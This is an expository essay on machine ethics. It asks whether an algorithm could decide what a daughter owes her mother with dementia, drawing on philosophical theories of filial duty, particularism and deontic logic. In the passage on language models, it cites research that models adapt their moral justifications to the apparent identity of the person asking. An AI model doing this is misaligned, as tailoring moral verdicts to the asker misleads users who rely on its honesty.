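# Machine ethics and whether an algorithm can decide what a person owes to others

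## What it means to owe something to someone, and to let an algorithm decide it

Machine ethics is the research field that tries to make machines reason or act morally. It differs from the ethics of how people use machines. It would have to include the large part of morality that concerns what a person owes to particular others, such as a parent, a child, a neighbour or, in many traditions, God.

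Suppose a woman's mother has dementia and can no longer live alone. The woman has a full-time job, two teenagers and a small spare room. She describes all this to a chatbot and asks whether she must take her mother in. Whether the chatbot's answer could count as a decision about her duty depends on what sort of duty she has and on exactly what she was asking.

### Duties to someone in particular

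Philosophers call a duty directed when one person owes it to another. In De Kenessey's (2024) example, a person has to call their mother on her birthday, and also owes it to her to call. Similarly, someone who tramples another person's sand castle for fun does wrong and also wrongs the builder. Darwall, in *Bipolar Obligation*, distinguishes an obligation "period", where anyone demands the act as a representative person, from an obligation to someone, who then holds a claim of her own. On the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mother has a claim to the call exactly when the caller has a duty to her to make it.

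Philosophers disagree about what it adds to say that a duty is owed "to her". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* describes two families of answers. Interest theories link the duty to what is good for the person owed. Standing theories link it to her power to demand the act or, in Hillel Steiner's version, to waive the duty. *Directed Duties and Moral Repair* starts instead with the aftermath of a breach. If J breaks a promise to S, S is the right person to receive the apology and redress, and has the power to forgive.

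If the daughter wrongly refuses to take her mother in, she owes her mother an apology, and no chatbot can accept it on her mother's behalf. Her mother could also release her from the duty, which would change the answer even if the illness and the spare room stayed the same. Advanced dementia is a difficult case for the standing theories, because the only person who could waive the duty may no longer be able to.

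A directed duty need not be a special one, since the builder of the sand castle has a claim against everybody on the beach. A special obligation arises from a relationship, a promise or a past favour, and people do not owe it to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* contrasts it with natural duties, which all persons owe to all others. Anyone who knows that a stranger beside them at a bar has poison in her drink has to warn her. But if you promised to remind a friend that he has given up alcohol for Lent, you in particular have to remind him. The daughter probably has both kinds of duty. Any passer-by who found her mother wandering in the road would have to help, but taking her mother in permanently seems to be the family's responsibility.

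Consequentialists, who hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences, accept this division only superficially. They can explain why daughters should usually look after their own mothers: daughters are well placed to do it, and neglect by family hurts more than neglect by strangers. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a consequentialist choosing between x units of good for a friend and x + 1 for a stranger, with no further effects, has to pick the stranger. A program that maximised total welfare would do the same. It would treat a daughter's relationship to her mother only as information about who can help most easily.

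### Where the obligation to a parent comes from

A promise is the easiest source of obligation to accept, because the person who makes it chooses to. Voluntarists hold that every special obligation comes from some voluntary act. But hardly anyone has made a contract with their parents that trades care in childhood for care in old age, and tacit consent does not help much. It requires, among other things, that a person knows she is in a position to consent and can refuse without intolerable consequences. A small child meets neither condition. So the voluntarist has to say that a daughter who never took on an obligation to her mother owes her only what she owes everybody, and most people find that very hard to believe. Even when there is a promise, the person owed the care can be different from the person who receives it. If the daughter promised her dying father that she would care for her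 mother, she owes that care to him.

Gratitude does not depend on choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Filial Obligation* describes a theory that draws on Fred Berger, for whom gratitude responds to another person's benevolence rather than to the benefit itself. A child can therefore owe gratitude for food and shelter that her parents had to provide anyway, if they provided it out of care for her, but she owes none for an expensive education they bought to keep up the family's social standing. Gratitude also cannot require her to give up control over the shape of her own life, since that would destroy the mutual respect it is supposed to express. Brynn Welch objects that the theory does not settle what the daughter must do in practice, such as whether flowers are enough or she has to pay for years of nursing.

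Other philosophers look to the relationship itself. Jane English modelled the duties of grown children on friendship. On her view, these duties last as long as a loving, voluntary relationship lasts, and they vary with what each side needs and can give. Simon Keller objects that people may end a friendship because they drifted apart, but that doesn't excuse neglecting good parents. On his own theory, a child ought to provide a "special good", one that the parent can get from almost nobody else, if the parent needs it, the child can provide it, and the parent has provided or now provides special goods to the child. Keller places these duties within a reciprocal relationship, and Welch challenges this with a case very close to the one above. A wealthy daughter could argue that she owes nothing to her mother, who has dementia, because her mother no longer contributes anything to the relationship.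 That would be callous, and Welch takes it as a sign that the theory leaves out what the mother deserves.

Welch's replacement combines gratitude with special goods, and in one respect it is more demanding than Keller's view. Keller denies that a child has to pursue a particular career for her parents' sake. Welch holds that a daughter ought to pursue a better-paid career if it is open to her and would let her meet her mother's needs, so long as mutual respect survives.

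Another view is that relationships strengthen reasons that everyone already has. The mother's need gives everyone a reason to help, and being her daughter makes that reason strong enough to become an obligation. This explains the daughter's obligation without claiming that her mother is worth more than other people. The view works less well for loyalty, since nobody has even a weak reason to be loyal to everyone.

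These accounts differ on what the woman owes her mother. If the two have not spoken for ten years, she has no filial duty under English's theory but may still owe a good deal under Berger's. Once she knows what she owes her mother, she still has to weigh it against what she owes her teenagers. W. D. Ross called such duties prima facie, meaning that each holds unless a weightier one overrides it, but he gave no method for weighing them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is plausible that no general rule for doing so exists. If so, a programmer cannot solve the weighing problem by collecting more data about the family.

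### Three readings of the question

The daughter may want to know what some accepted rule requires. She and her brothers may have signed an agreement on how to share the care, or she may belong to a religious community whose code covers the case. The task is then to gather the facts, find the relevant clause, and work out the result. This can be difficult, but somebody else can check the answer.

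Or she may want to know what people would say, in which case the program has to predict their judgments. In some places this is easy. *On dementia, duties, and daughters* (Dogan, Taneska et al., 2024) reports that most people in North Macedonia regard caring for aged parents as the natural and moral order of things, and that failing to do so brings public shame. It cites surveys in which almost 80% of respondents in the Balkans felt pressure to provide informal care, even at the expense of their careers. A program that predicted people there would say a daughter should care for her parents would very likely be right, but the prediction would leave open whether that expectation is fair to daughters.

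Such predictions can also be self-fulfilling. *Relational Responsibility* (2025) cites research from Norway in which elderly women received 34% more formal care if they had a son than if they had a daughter, because care managers assumed that daughters would do more. The daughters then had to make up the difference, which confirmed the assumption.

On the remaining reading, she knows what the neighbours think, has no rule that decides the matter, and asks what she ought to do. Answering her means settling an open question. The main case in the North Macedonian paper shows how open such a question can be. A nurse and a social worker visited an old couple near Skopje. The husband was frail and overwhelmed by caring for his wife, who had severe dementia, and their three adult daughters had taken no part. With no formal services to call on, the nurse and social worker got the father's consent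 and telephoned the daughters. One daughter began to attend every visit, and the mother's care improved. Afterwards the nurse wondered whether the daughters had felt threatened by the call, but the social worker showed no such unease. Dogan and colleagues conclude that the state was mostly at fault because it had left the family without professional care. Keller's theory also makes the state's failure relevant, since long-term care becomes a special good where a society doesn't provide it, and the child's duty grows as a result.

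A reply can be correct on one reading of the question and wrong on another. A chatbot can shift between readings within a paragraph without indicating it, so a reader who wanted to explore the open question may get a prediction instead.

### Informing, recommending, binding

The role of the output also matters. An algorithm can inform the daughter by listing the local day centres, the cost of a nursing home, the relevant law and perhaps the arguments above, leaving the conclusion to her. It can recommend that she take her mother in. Its output is binding when a person or body with authority treats it as the decision, as a welfare office would if it cut the mother's home care because its software had recorded an able daughter nearby. The same code could be used in all three cases, which differ in what people have agreed, or been told, to do with the result.

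In practice the boundaries are unclear. The nurse near Skopje only asked for help, yet she worried about pressure. The Norwegian care managers did not order any daughter to do anything.

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor separates whether a machine can decide competently from whether people should let it. A robot might be perfectly able to choose someone's next meal, but she could still reasonably prefer to choose it herself. Moor does see room for machines where humans are biased or incompetent, and his example is the distribution of aid after Hurricane Katrina, which people handled badly. That example suits a machine unusually well because, unlike the daughter's case, it involves general duties to strangers and enormous logistics, and doesn't depend on whether one particular person would waive her claim.

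### Machine ethics and its machines

The phrase "machine ethics" dates to at least 1987, when Mitchell Waldrop used it in a magazine article, but a research field formed around it only in the 2000s, with a workshop paper in 2004 and the first dedicated symposium in 2005. Usage still varies. Misselhorn's *Artificial Moral Agents* uses "artificial morality" for the work of building such agents and "machine ethics" for the philosophical study of them.

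The field's standard classification, by Moor, has four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have moral consequences, intended or not, such as the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of child riders. An implicit ethical agent has moral considerations built into its design, as a cash machine does when it pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent handles moral information about a variety of situations and works out what to do, even when principles conflict. In 2009 Moor could find this kind only in fiction, in Isaac Asimov's robots with their three laws. A full ethical agent does the same and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, like a normal adult human. Moor thought researchers should aim for explicit agents and leave full ones to speculation. The scheme has lasted, and Czyszczoń (2025) asks whether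 it still helps regulators now that the European Union has an AI Act.

Programmers can give an explicit agent its ethics by writing the rules by hand or by having the machine learn from judgments that people have already made. Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* lists early attempts at learning. In 2005 Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed mining the web for what people had considered acceptable and using the statistics to answer new questions. A year later Marcello Guarini suggested training neural networks on existing cases. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson combined the two approaches by having a learning algorithm extract an explicit principle from cases that humans have judged.

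Handwritten rules suit the application of a settled rule and learned judgments suit prediction, but neither method gives an obvious way to settle an open question. Scientific American's article concludes from this that machines should make no autonomous decisions in situations where ethicists disagree. On the hardest reading of the daughter's question, that ban would stop a machine from deciding it for her, but not from informing her.

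The chatbot she used runs on a language model, a system that developers train on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. They then train it further on example answers and ratings of its replies. Its answers to moral questions therefore reflect both what people have written about such questions and what the developers chose to reward.

That complicates a test Moor proposed. Because humans disagree about verdicts, he wanted to judge a machine's moral competence mainly by the justifications it gives. A language model can write equally persuasive cases for and against taking the mother in, so persuasive reasons are weaker evidence of competence than they seemed in 2009.

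### What different kinds of evidence can show

People use calculators every day to apply settled rules on inheritance, alms and child support. The calculators' record shows how far algorithms can apply such rules, and where they run into trouble because people dispute the facts or the rule. Formal proofs can establish what follows from a given set of duties, or that no program could work it out in every case, but only for duties that someone has stated in a formal language. A research prototype shows that a method works on the cases its builders chose, but this is little evidence that it will work on others.

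Most tests of language models compare a model's answers with those of some group of people. They measure how well the model predicts those answers, so a model could score perfectly while repeating an unfair expectation about daughters. Experiments on people who receive machine advice measure whether the advice changes what they think or do, and bad advice may well do that too. Religious authorities can say who has the standing to give a ruling within their own tradition, and so whether an algorithm's output could bind a believer.

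The work on the open question is mainly philosophical argument. It addresses whether any rule exists for a program to follow, and whether the daughter may act on a machine's verdict without understanding the reasons herself, which would be moral deference.

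## Philosophical arguments on whether obligations can be written as rules

Codifiability is the claim that someone without moral judgment could work out what morality requires by applying rules. If it is true, philosophers could find the rules, programmers could encode them, and a machine with the facts could work out what a daughter owes her mother. Most of the debate is between generalists, who think that morality rests on principles, and particularists, who deny it. A generalist can still reject codifiability, because applying a principle may require judgment.

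### Adding up pleasures and pains

Jeremy Bentham described something close to a procedure in his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). Someone judging an act starts with one person it affects and estimates how intense each resulting pleasure or pain is, how long it lasts, how certain it is and how soon it comes. They also allow for further pleasures or pains that it is likely to bring. They then subtract the pains from the pleasures, do the same for everybody else affected, and add up the results. Bentham did not expect people to do all this before every decision, but he thought they should keep it in mind.

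Act utilitarianism requires the act *a* with the highest total U(*a*) = Σ uᵢ(*a*), where uᵢ(*a*) is the net welfare that person *i* gets from *a*. Once someone has supplied the welfare numbers, finding the required act takes only addition and comparison.

Utilitarianism is hard to apply directly because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains, an act has too many far-reaching consequences for anyone to work out in time. Utilitarians therefore often separate the standard that makes acts right from the guides people should use day to day. Similarly, "buy low, sell high" defines success on the stock market but is useless as advice, whereas an investor can follow "have a diversified portfolio". A faster computer would help with the calculation, but it would still lack information about how a mother will feel after six months in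 her child's spare room.

Another argument for computability, which doesn't depend on utilitarianism, is that moral judgment rests on regularities, and a program can contain regularities. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts supervenience, the view that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. People also judge new cases with some reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, written by the particularist Jonathan Dancy, presents the generalist's view that this ability, unless it is magic, must rest on at least an implicit knowledge of regularities that connect ordinary facts to moral verdicts.

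Supervenience alone guarantees only that there is a correct table matching every possible situation to its verdict. Both sides agree that such a table wouldn't be a moral principle, since it would be full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing. It would also be little help to a programmer, because nobody could write it without already knowing the verdicts.

### Making room for family

In 1793 William Godwin argued that people should add up benefits impartially even when their own family is involved, a conclusion few people have been able to believe. If a man can rescue only one person from a fire, Godwin argued, he should save the archbishop Fénelon, whose books benefit thousands, rather than a chambermaid, even if she is his wife or mother.

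A theory can avoid the result by weighting people's welfare. The agent then maximises Σ wᵢuᵢ(*a*), with a larger w for those close to her. In the earlier choice between x units of good for a friend and x + 1 for a stranger, with the stranger's weight set at 1, she should help the friend if the friend's weight exceeds 1 + 1/x, which is 1.1 when x is 10. The weights depend on who is acting, so a daughter gives her mother's welfare extra weight but her neighbour does not.

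Rules can also be agent-relative. "Look after your own parents" gives each person a different aim, whereas a neutral rule would give everyone the same aim, that as many parents as possible are cared for by their children. Suppose a daughter could bring two other neglectful daughters back to their mothers, but only by abandoning her own. The neutral rule favours abandoning her mother, and the agent-relative rule forbids it. A program can include this kind of partiality simply by using a variable for the person who is asking.

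The formula does not establish why a mother should count one and a half times as much as a stranger rather than five times, or whether ten years of silence should lower her weight. Whoever chooses the weights settles these open questions before the program runs.

Assigning weights to welfare also leaves out the mother's power to release her daughter from the duty. The programmer would have to add one condition for that and another to check that the mother understood what she was waiving.

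### Ross's list and the missing ranking

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross listed several prima facie duties instead of trying to derive everything from one principle. The duties are to keep promises, make up for wrongs one has done, be grateful to benefactors, promote justice, help others, improve oneself and not cause harm. Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism*, gives a similar list for theories of this type, but he drops self-improvement and adds giving special weight to the welfare of people with whom one has special connections.

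A strict ranking of these duties would be easy to program. In the form Hooker describes, the worst kind of act is forbidden absolutely, the next worst is allowed only when there is no other way to avoid the worst, and so on down the list. But every ranking seems to give the wrong answer in some cases. If keeping promises ranks above helping others, a man driving to a lunch appointment must pass the victim of a car accident to keep it. If the order is reversed, he must break any promise whenever he could do slightly more good elsewhere. Ross concluded that each duty can outweigh the others, depending on the details, and he saw no use in looking for principles without exceptions about what a person should do overall.

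On a view like Ross's, people need judgment even before duties conflict. If the daughter said years ago, "I'd never put you in a home," she and her mother could disagree about whether that was a promise or a comforting remark. Hooker points out that a person who rightly breaks a promise for a more pressing duty still owes the other party at least an apology afterward. A program that reported only the more pressing duty would omit this remaining obligation.

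Ross gives a programmer a list of duties but no rule for weighing them against each other. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson propose drawing a principle for this from cases where the right act is clear.

### McDowell on what a good person knows

Ross gave no rule for combining duties, and McDowell (1979) argues in *Virtue and Reason* that no such rule can be written. He says a kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness. This takes more than gentleness, because one person's rights sometimes matter more than another's hurt feelings, and a kind person has to be able to tell when. Kindness therefore involves fairness, and by the same reasoning each virtue involves all the others. He concludes that a good person has a single complex sensitivity to what situations require.

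McDowell thinks that no reasonably adult moral outlook can be written down as a universal principle. However subtle the code, its author will meet cases in which applying it mechanically strikes her as wrong, even though she has not changed her mind. A generalist would say that a person knows what to do by deducing it from a universal principle about how to live and a fact about the situation. A machine could carry out that deduction, but only if somebody could write the principle down.

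He offers little direct argument for this. He cites Aristotle's view that the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part, and he thinks the point should be obvious to anyone without a certain prejudice about rationality. He mainly tries to remove that prejudice, which is the idea that a person who judges consistently must be following some rule, stated or not.

McDowell borrows an example from Wittgenstein. A man who has been adding 2 reaches 1000 and continues with 1004 and 1008, and nobody can get him to admit a mistake. His steps up to 1000 fitted the instruction "add 2", but they also fitted whatever he was really doing. So no finite stretch of behaviour can show that someone's mind is mechanically following a rule. People are still right to expect one another to continue with 1002. McDowell, following Stanley Cavell, thinks this confidence rests on shared human responses,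 including a shared sense of what is similar to what. If even arithmetic depends on such responses, moral judgment is not less rational because its dependence on them is more obvious. Someone who runs out of arguments and can only ask "Don't you see?" may still be right.

Moral teaching fits this picture quite well. Adults show a child what to do in a few cases and talk a little about why, and the child goes on to handle new ones. On the generalist's account, the child has somehow worked out a universal formula that the adults themselves can't state. McDowell thinks it simpler to say that the examples changed what she notices. A good person who skips a party to comfort a friend sees the friend's trouble as the fact that matters, and may not weigh the party at all. In McDowell's vocabulary, her view of the situation can "silence" a consideration that would otherwise have been a reason, whereas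 a weighted sum would still include it.

The Wittgensteinian part of this applies to addition as much as to ethics, and pocket calculators add correctly, so it proves less about machines than it may seem to. McDowell allows that a physiological mechanism could give good scientific grounds for expecting somebody to write 1002, but he thinks it would not explain the person's sense of going on in the same way. He imagines a man who writes the right numbers but feels that sheer habit has taken over from his reason. A machine might be in that man's position, or have no feelings at all, and still write 1002. Only McDowell's claim that every code eventually goes wrong bears on a machine's verdicts, and he makes that claim about codes that people write down.

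### Favours that create no debt

Dancy holds that a feature that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or may even count against the act. He calls this the holism of reasons. He therefore rejects Ross's view that keeping a promise always counts in an act's favour, even when something else outweighs it.

Dancy thinks moral reasons depend on context in the same way as reasons for belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue, and no longer even a weak reason to believe it is red. Similarly, he thinks that although wiping a torturer's sweating brow would be considerate, that is no reason to do it. Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, adds that one should usually return a borrowed object, but not to a lender who turns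 out to have stolen it.

Gratitude works like this too. Suppose a neighbour drove the mother to hospital every week all winter because he was fond of her. When he breaks his leg, the daughter has a reason to do his shopping. Now suppose another man paid off the daughter's overdraft to gain a hold over her, and brings it up when he wants her to sign a false reference. He did her a large favour, but she owes him no gratitude for it, and if anything it is a reason to keep away from him. It would be odd to say that she does owe him gratitude but that her duty to be honest outweighs it.

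A generalist can rewrite the rule so that people owe gratitude only for benefits given out of goodwill, which is roughly Berger's theory. But the new rule also has difficult cases. The neighbour may have been fond of the mother and also hoped for something in her will. He may have meant well but ignored her repeated requests to be left alone. The generalist can add a clause for each case, but Dancy sees no obvious stopping point.

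He also thinks that a complete set of clauses would misdescribe the daughter's reason for doing the shopping, which is that the neighbour drove her mother to hospital. The neighbour's lack of ulterior motives is only an enabling condition, meaning that it allows the drives to count as a reason but is not a further reason.

The distinction between a reason and an enabling condition makes very little difference to a programmer, because code that checks for goodwill before recording a debt gives the same verdict whichever term philosophers use. Hooker argued in a later paper that the distinction, even if sound, does not entail particularism. Generalists also reply that a consideration could count for an act in one case and against it in another in a perfectly regular way. Kant, on one reading, thought that a person's happiness counts in favour of an act when pursuing it is consistent with the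 moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. On that view happiness is a reason only in some cases, as holism allows, but a strict rule determines which. Dancy answers that any principles in a holistic world would be "cosmic accidents", but a programmer could make good use of an accidental pattern.

For machines, the important question is whether the list of conditions ever ends. Selim Berker, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, describes a function that takes all the reasons in a situation, and whether each counts for or against an action, and returns a verdict. He argues that particularists must hold that this function has no finite expression. If they are right, no program could get every case right, because every program is finite. Berker thinks this position undermines itself, because if the way reasons combine cannot be stated, it is hard to explain what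 it means for a reason to count in favour of anything. Philosophers still dispute his objection. But no number of examples like the bought favour could establish that every finite rule is incomplete, because each example shows only that a particular rule is.

### Patterns too complex to state

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith think there must be a pattern. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, published in 2000, they start with ordinary cases in which learning a descriptive fact changes someone's moral judgment. Someone learns that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. Then she learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and judges it right. Later she hears that many more people died as a result, and judges it wrong again.

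Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reconstructs the main argument of Jackson and his colleagues in order to criticise it. People learn a word like "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. According to the argument, finite creatures could not do this unless the acts had something in common that they could recognise. The common element may be extremely complex, and it may be disjunctive, so that every wrong act has feature F1 or F2 or F3. Without it, people who use the word consistently would be responding to no pattern, and they would have no reason to demand explanations of apparent inconsistency, as they do when they ask a defender of abortion why she opposes infanticide.

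Tsu finds this unconvincing. He asks how anyone learns the pattern if it is so complex. He points to Eleanor Rosch's experiments, in which people identified robins as birds faster than they identified penguins as birds. Rosch proposed that people learn concepts from the properties of typical examples, which need not belong to every member. John Horty's work on default reasoning suggests something similar. People who are told that Tweety is a bird infer that Tweety flies, and they withdraw that inference when they hear that Tweety is a penguin.

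Tsu's last example concerns duties to parents. A Chinese observer may recognise filial piety in an elderly man who dances in bright costumes before his parents. A foreigner could watch several such performances, spot everything they have in common, and still not understand why anyone calls them pious. On the view Tsu draws from McDowell, pious acts are united by the way people with a shared form of life respond to them.

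These objections weaken the claim that wrong acts must share a feature much more than they weaken the claim that a machine could tell which acts people call wrong. A program can compare a new case with typical ones and reason with defaults, which logicians have already formalised. Neural networks recognise faces without a written definition of a face, so a finite system can learn a pattern that nobody can state. Tsu's foreigner is a more serious problem, because a machine would have to learn from the responses of people inside the practice and would learn their mistakes too.

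### Whether others can rely on a judge without rules

Hooker's best-known objection to particularism is practical. Suppose you and another farmer can each save your crops only with the other's help, and the other farmer needs help first. You know only the farmer's moral outlook, and neither the law nor concern for reputation will ensure that the farmer keeps a promise to help you in return. If the farmer is Patty, a particularist, she may decide when your harvest comes that her promise gives her no reason to help you, and any fact at all might lead her to that conclusion. If the farmer is Gerry, who holds a view like Ross's, he will always give a fair promise some weight, and only a limited range of things could override it. He would break his promise to save a parent or friend from death or serious injury, but not to spend the week working for Oxfam, even though he could prevent more suffering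 there.

Gerry isn't perfectly predictable. Hooker admits that it is unclear who counts as close to Gerry, and where between one in a million and one in two a risk to Gerry's mother becomes large enough to justify leaving your crop to rot. But most people would rather make the deal with Gerry than with Patty.

This does not show that Gerry's principles are true, as Hooker acknowledges. He notes that someone who never broke a promise would be the most trustworthy partner but would sometimes act wrongly. He claims only that if two moral views are otherwise equally plausible, the one that lets strangers trust each other is better. The argument is strong for a welfare office, where families need to know in advance how officials will treat them. It is weaker for a daughter thinking about her mother, who knows her well and does not have to guess at her principles.

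Hooker also says that he completely trusts his friends who call themselves particularists, because he has seen how they behave. A good record can therefore replace known principles as a reason for trust. There is little else on which to base trust in a system that has learned from examples and has no stated rules.

### Systems that learn from examples

Language models come closer than any rulebook to the learner that McDowell and Dancy describe. They are trained on a huge number of passages in which favours matter in different ways, and nobody has to write them a definition of gratitude. Dancy compares moral competence with knowing how to use the word "and", which has no core meaning that covers both "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher". Language models use "and" very well, so if his comparison is good, there is some reason to expect that they could also learn when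 a favour creates an obligation.

There is evidence that language models learn moral distinctions of some kind. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which researchers used a simple linear formula to read moral foundations, broad categories such as care, fairness and loyalty, from a model's internal activity. The paper suggests that training on large amounts of text can produce moral abstractions without explicit moral instruction. But it also cites Nunes and colleagues, who found gaps between the abstract principles that models endorse and their verdicts on concrete cases, and Simmons, who found that models adapt their justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

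Those two studies date from 2024 and 2022, and newer models may do better. But when a model changes its answer, somebody still has to decide whether it responded to a morally relevant difference, and particularism makes that harder. On Dancy's view, a good judge's verdicts *should* vary with context. The neighbour's motive is relevant, while the daughter's politics or spelling presumably are not, but without principles there is no general test for telling such differences apart. People can only compare cases and use their own judgment.

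The training examples also need verdicts, which come from people. Delphi, a research system from 2021, learned from the judgments of crowd workers. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), which probes the moral principles Delphi learned, reports critics' objection that an average of moral judgments often reflects the majority or the status quo and "is not inherently correct". On that view, a system could predict the crowd's judgments perfectly and still be wrong. McDowell's pupil learns instead from someone who already sees what situations require. To give a machine such a teacher, its developers would have to decide whose judgment about mothers and daughters is right, which is again an open question.

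Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who, told to keep adding 2, writes 1004 after 1000. The problem is more troubling for language models than for people. Any finite set of training examples fits many ways of going on, and people expect one another to go on alike because they share a nature and a way of life. A language model has read an enormous amount about that life without living it. Researchers have to test, case by case, whether the reading is enough for it to go on as people would.

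### Which algorithms the arguments rule out

The case against short explicit rules is strong. No fixed ranking of Ross's duties resolves every conflict between them, and simple rules about gratitude fail for favours like the paid-off overdraft. A utilitarian can still reply that her single rule is both short and correct, but she must then agree with Godwin about the fire.

None of these arguments rules out a long, unstated pattern stored in the numbers of a trained network, which is as much an algorithm as a tax calculator is. Only the claim that the way reasons combine cannot be finitely expressed would count against it, and that claim would show only that the network could not be right in every case. If human brains are finite mechanisms, the same limit would apply to the wisest human judge. Later proofs about what programs can compute concern a separate, mathematical limit. Two other points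 do not show that a machine's verdicts would be wrong. McDowell may well be right that a machine could reach correct verdicts without any grasp of why they are correct, and Robert Sparrow's argument that ethics is personal raises doubt about who should judge.

The daughter's chatbot could therefore be right about her mother even if nobody can write down the rule it follows. She would then have no rule to check its answer against. She could look at how it had judged other families, but she would need to decide for herself whether those judgments were good and whether her own family was relevantly similar.

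## Formal results: the logic of duty and the limits of computation

Even if codifiability is true and someone has written down everything the daughter owes, a program still needs a logic for drawing conclusions from the list and enough time to finish. Logicians, computer scientists and economists have proved limits on what such a program can do.

### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic studies reasoning about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. McNamara and Prakken's *Introduction* dates the field to a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright. The best-known system of deontic logic, called standard deontic logic, adds an operator O to ordinary logic, which has symbols for "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→). Op means "it ought to be that p".

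Logicians usually explain O with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Some of these worlds are ideal, and Op ("p is obligatory") is true when p is true in every ideal world. One axiom says that if p → q is obligatory, then q is obligatory whenever p is (O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)). Another axiom, D, excludes conflicting obligations (¬(Op ∧ O¬p)). *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016), by Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen, explains that if p and ¬p were both obligatory, both would have to be true in every ideal world, so there could be no ideal world.

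Dropping D does not help much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out that in every system of this family, a single conflict makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. A program that recorded one conflict between the daughter's duties to her mother and her son would conclude that she ought to rob a bank, and also that she ought not to. So O has to stand for what somebody ought to do overall, and Ross's prima facie duties, which often conflict, need different symbols.

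In 1937, Jørgen Jørgensen raised a more basic doubt about whether logic applies to commands. In a valid argument, the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion, but commands do not seem to be true or false. Yet "love your neighbour as yourself" and "love yourself" do seem to entail "love your neighbour". *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) describes one way to avoid this problem, which is to treat a norm as a fact paired with the obligation it triggers. People can comply with such a norm or violate it, and it does not have to be true or false.

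### The man who ought to help his neighbours

In 1963 Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about a man called Jones, who ought to go and help his neighbours but doesn't go. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.

Nothing about this story seems contradictory, and none of the four sentences seems to follow from the others. Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming". With the translation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* calls the most natural, the story leads to a contradiction:

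1. Og (he ought to go)
2. O(g → t) (it ought to be that if he goes, he tells them)
3. ¬g → O¬t (if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them)
4. ¬g (he doesn't go)
5. O(g → t) → (Og → Ot) (the axiom that passes O through an "if")
6. Og → Ot (from 2 and 5)
7. Ot (from 1 and 6)
8. O¬t (from 3 and 4)
9. Ot ∧ O¬t (from 7 and 8)
10. ¬(Ot ∧ O¬t) (axiom D)

Lines 9 and 10 cannot both be true.

A different translation can remove the contradiction, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the obvious ones make one of the sentences redundant. If line 2 becomes g → Ot, it follows from the fact that Jones stays at home, because in classical logic an "if" sentence with a false condition is true. "If Jones goes, he ought to burn their house down" would be true for the same reason. If line 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from his duty to go, and so would a duty to do anything else if he doesn't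 go.

The instruction in line 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies once a person has failed in another. Duties to apologise, make amends or pay compensation are of this kind, so such obligations matter a great deal for what people owe each other. Standard deontic logic handles them badly even apart from the contradiction. Suppose you promise to help a friend on Friday, don't turn up, and therefore ought to apologise on Saturday. The system also derives that you ought to both keep the promise and apologise for breaking it.

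### Ranking the ways of failing

Many logicians avoid the contradiction with a conditional operator, O(q/p), which means that q ought to be the case given p. Preference-based logics explain this operator by ranking outcomes. Suppose the ranking for Jones, from best to worst, is:

- he goes and tells his neighbours
- he goes without telling them
- he stays at home and says nothing
- he stays at home after telling them he is coming

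O(q/p) is true when q holds in the best outcomes in which p holds. In the best outcome of all, Jones goes, so he ought to go. He tells his neighbours in the best outcome in which he goes, and says nothing in the best outcome in which he stays at home. All Chisholm's sentences are now true together without contradiction, because O(¬t/¬g) and the fact that Jones stays at home no longer imply an unconditional O¬t, which would mean that he says nothing in the best outcome of all.

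*Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) develops a system of this kind in which the four sentences can all be true together. *A semantics for obligations* (2008) holds that obligations and rankings can each be defined in terms of the other.

The same structure fits the daughter's case. Suppose the best outcome is that she takes her mother in, the second best is that she finds a good nursing home and visits often, and the worst is that she finds one but never visits. On this ranking, if she doesn't take her mother in, she ought to visit. A program using the standard system could fail as soon as she admitted she had decided not to take her mother in, which is when she might most need advice.

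But people also want to know what they ought to do now, in the situation they have created. In 2002, José Carmo and Andrew J. I. Jones proposed a logic that separates ideal obligations from actual ones. In the broken promise example, the ideal obligation is to keep the promise and not apologise, but once you have decided not to turn up, the actual obligation is to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which obligation should guide action. It suggests that the two obligations are of the same kind but hold at different times. The system has also needed repair, and *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) cites a 2017 paper by Kjos-Hanssen on a conflict between some of the system's conditions, as well as a revised version of the system from 2022.

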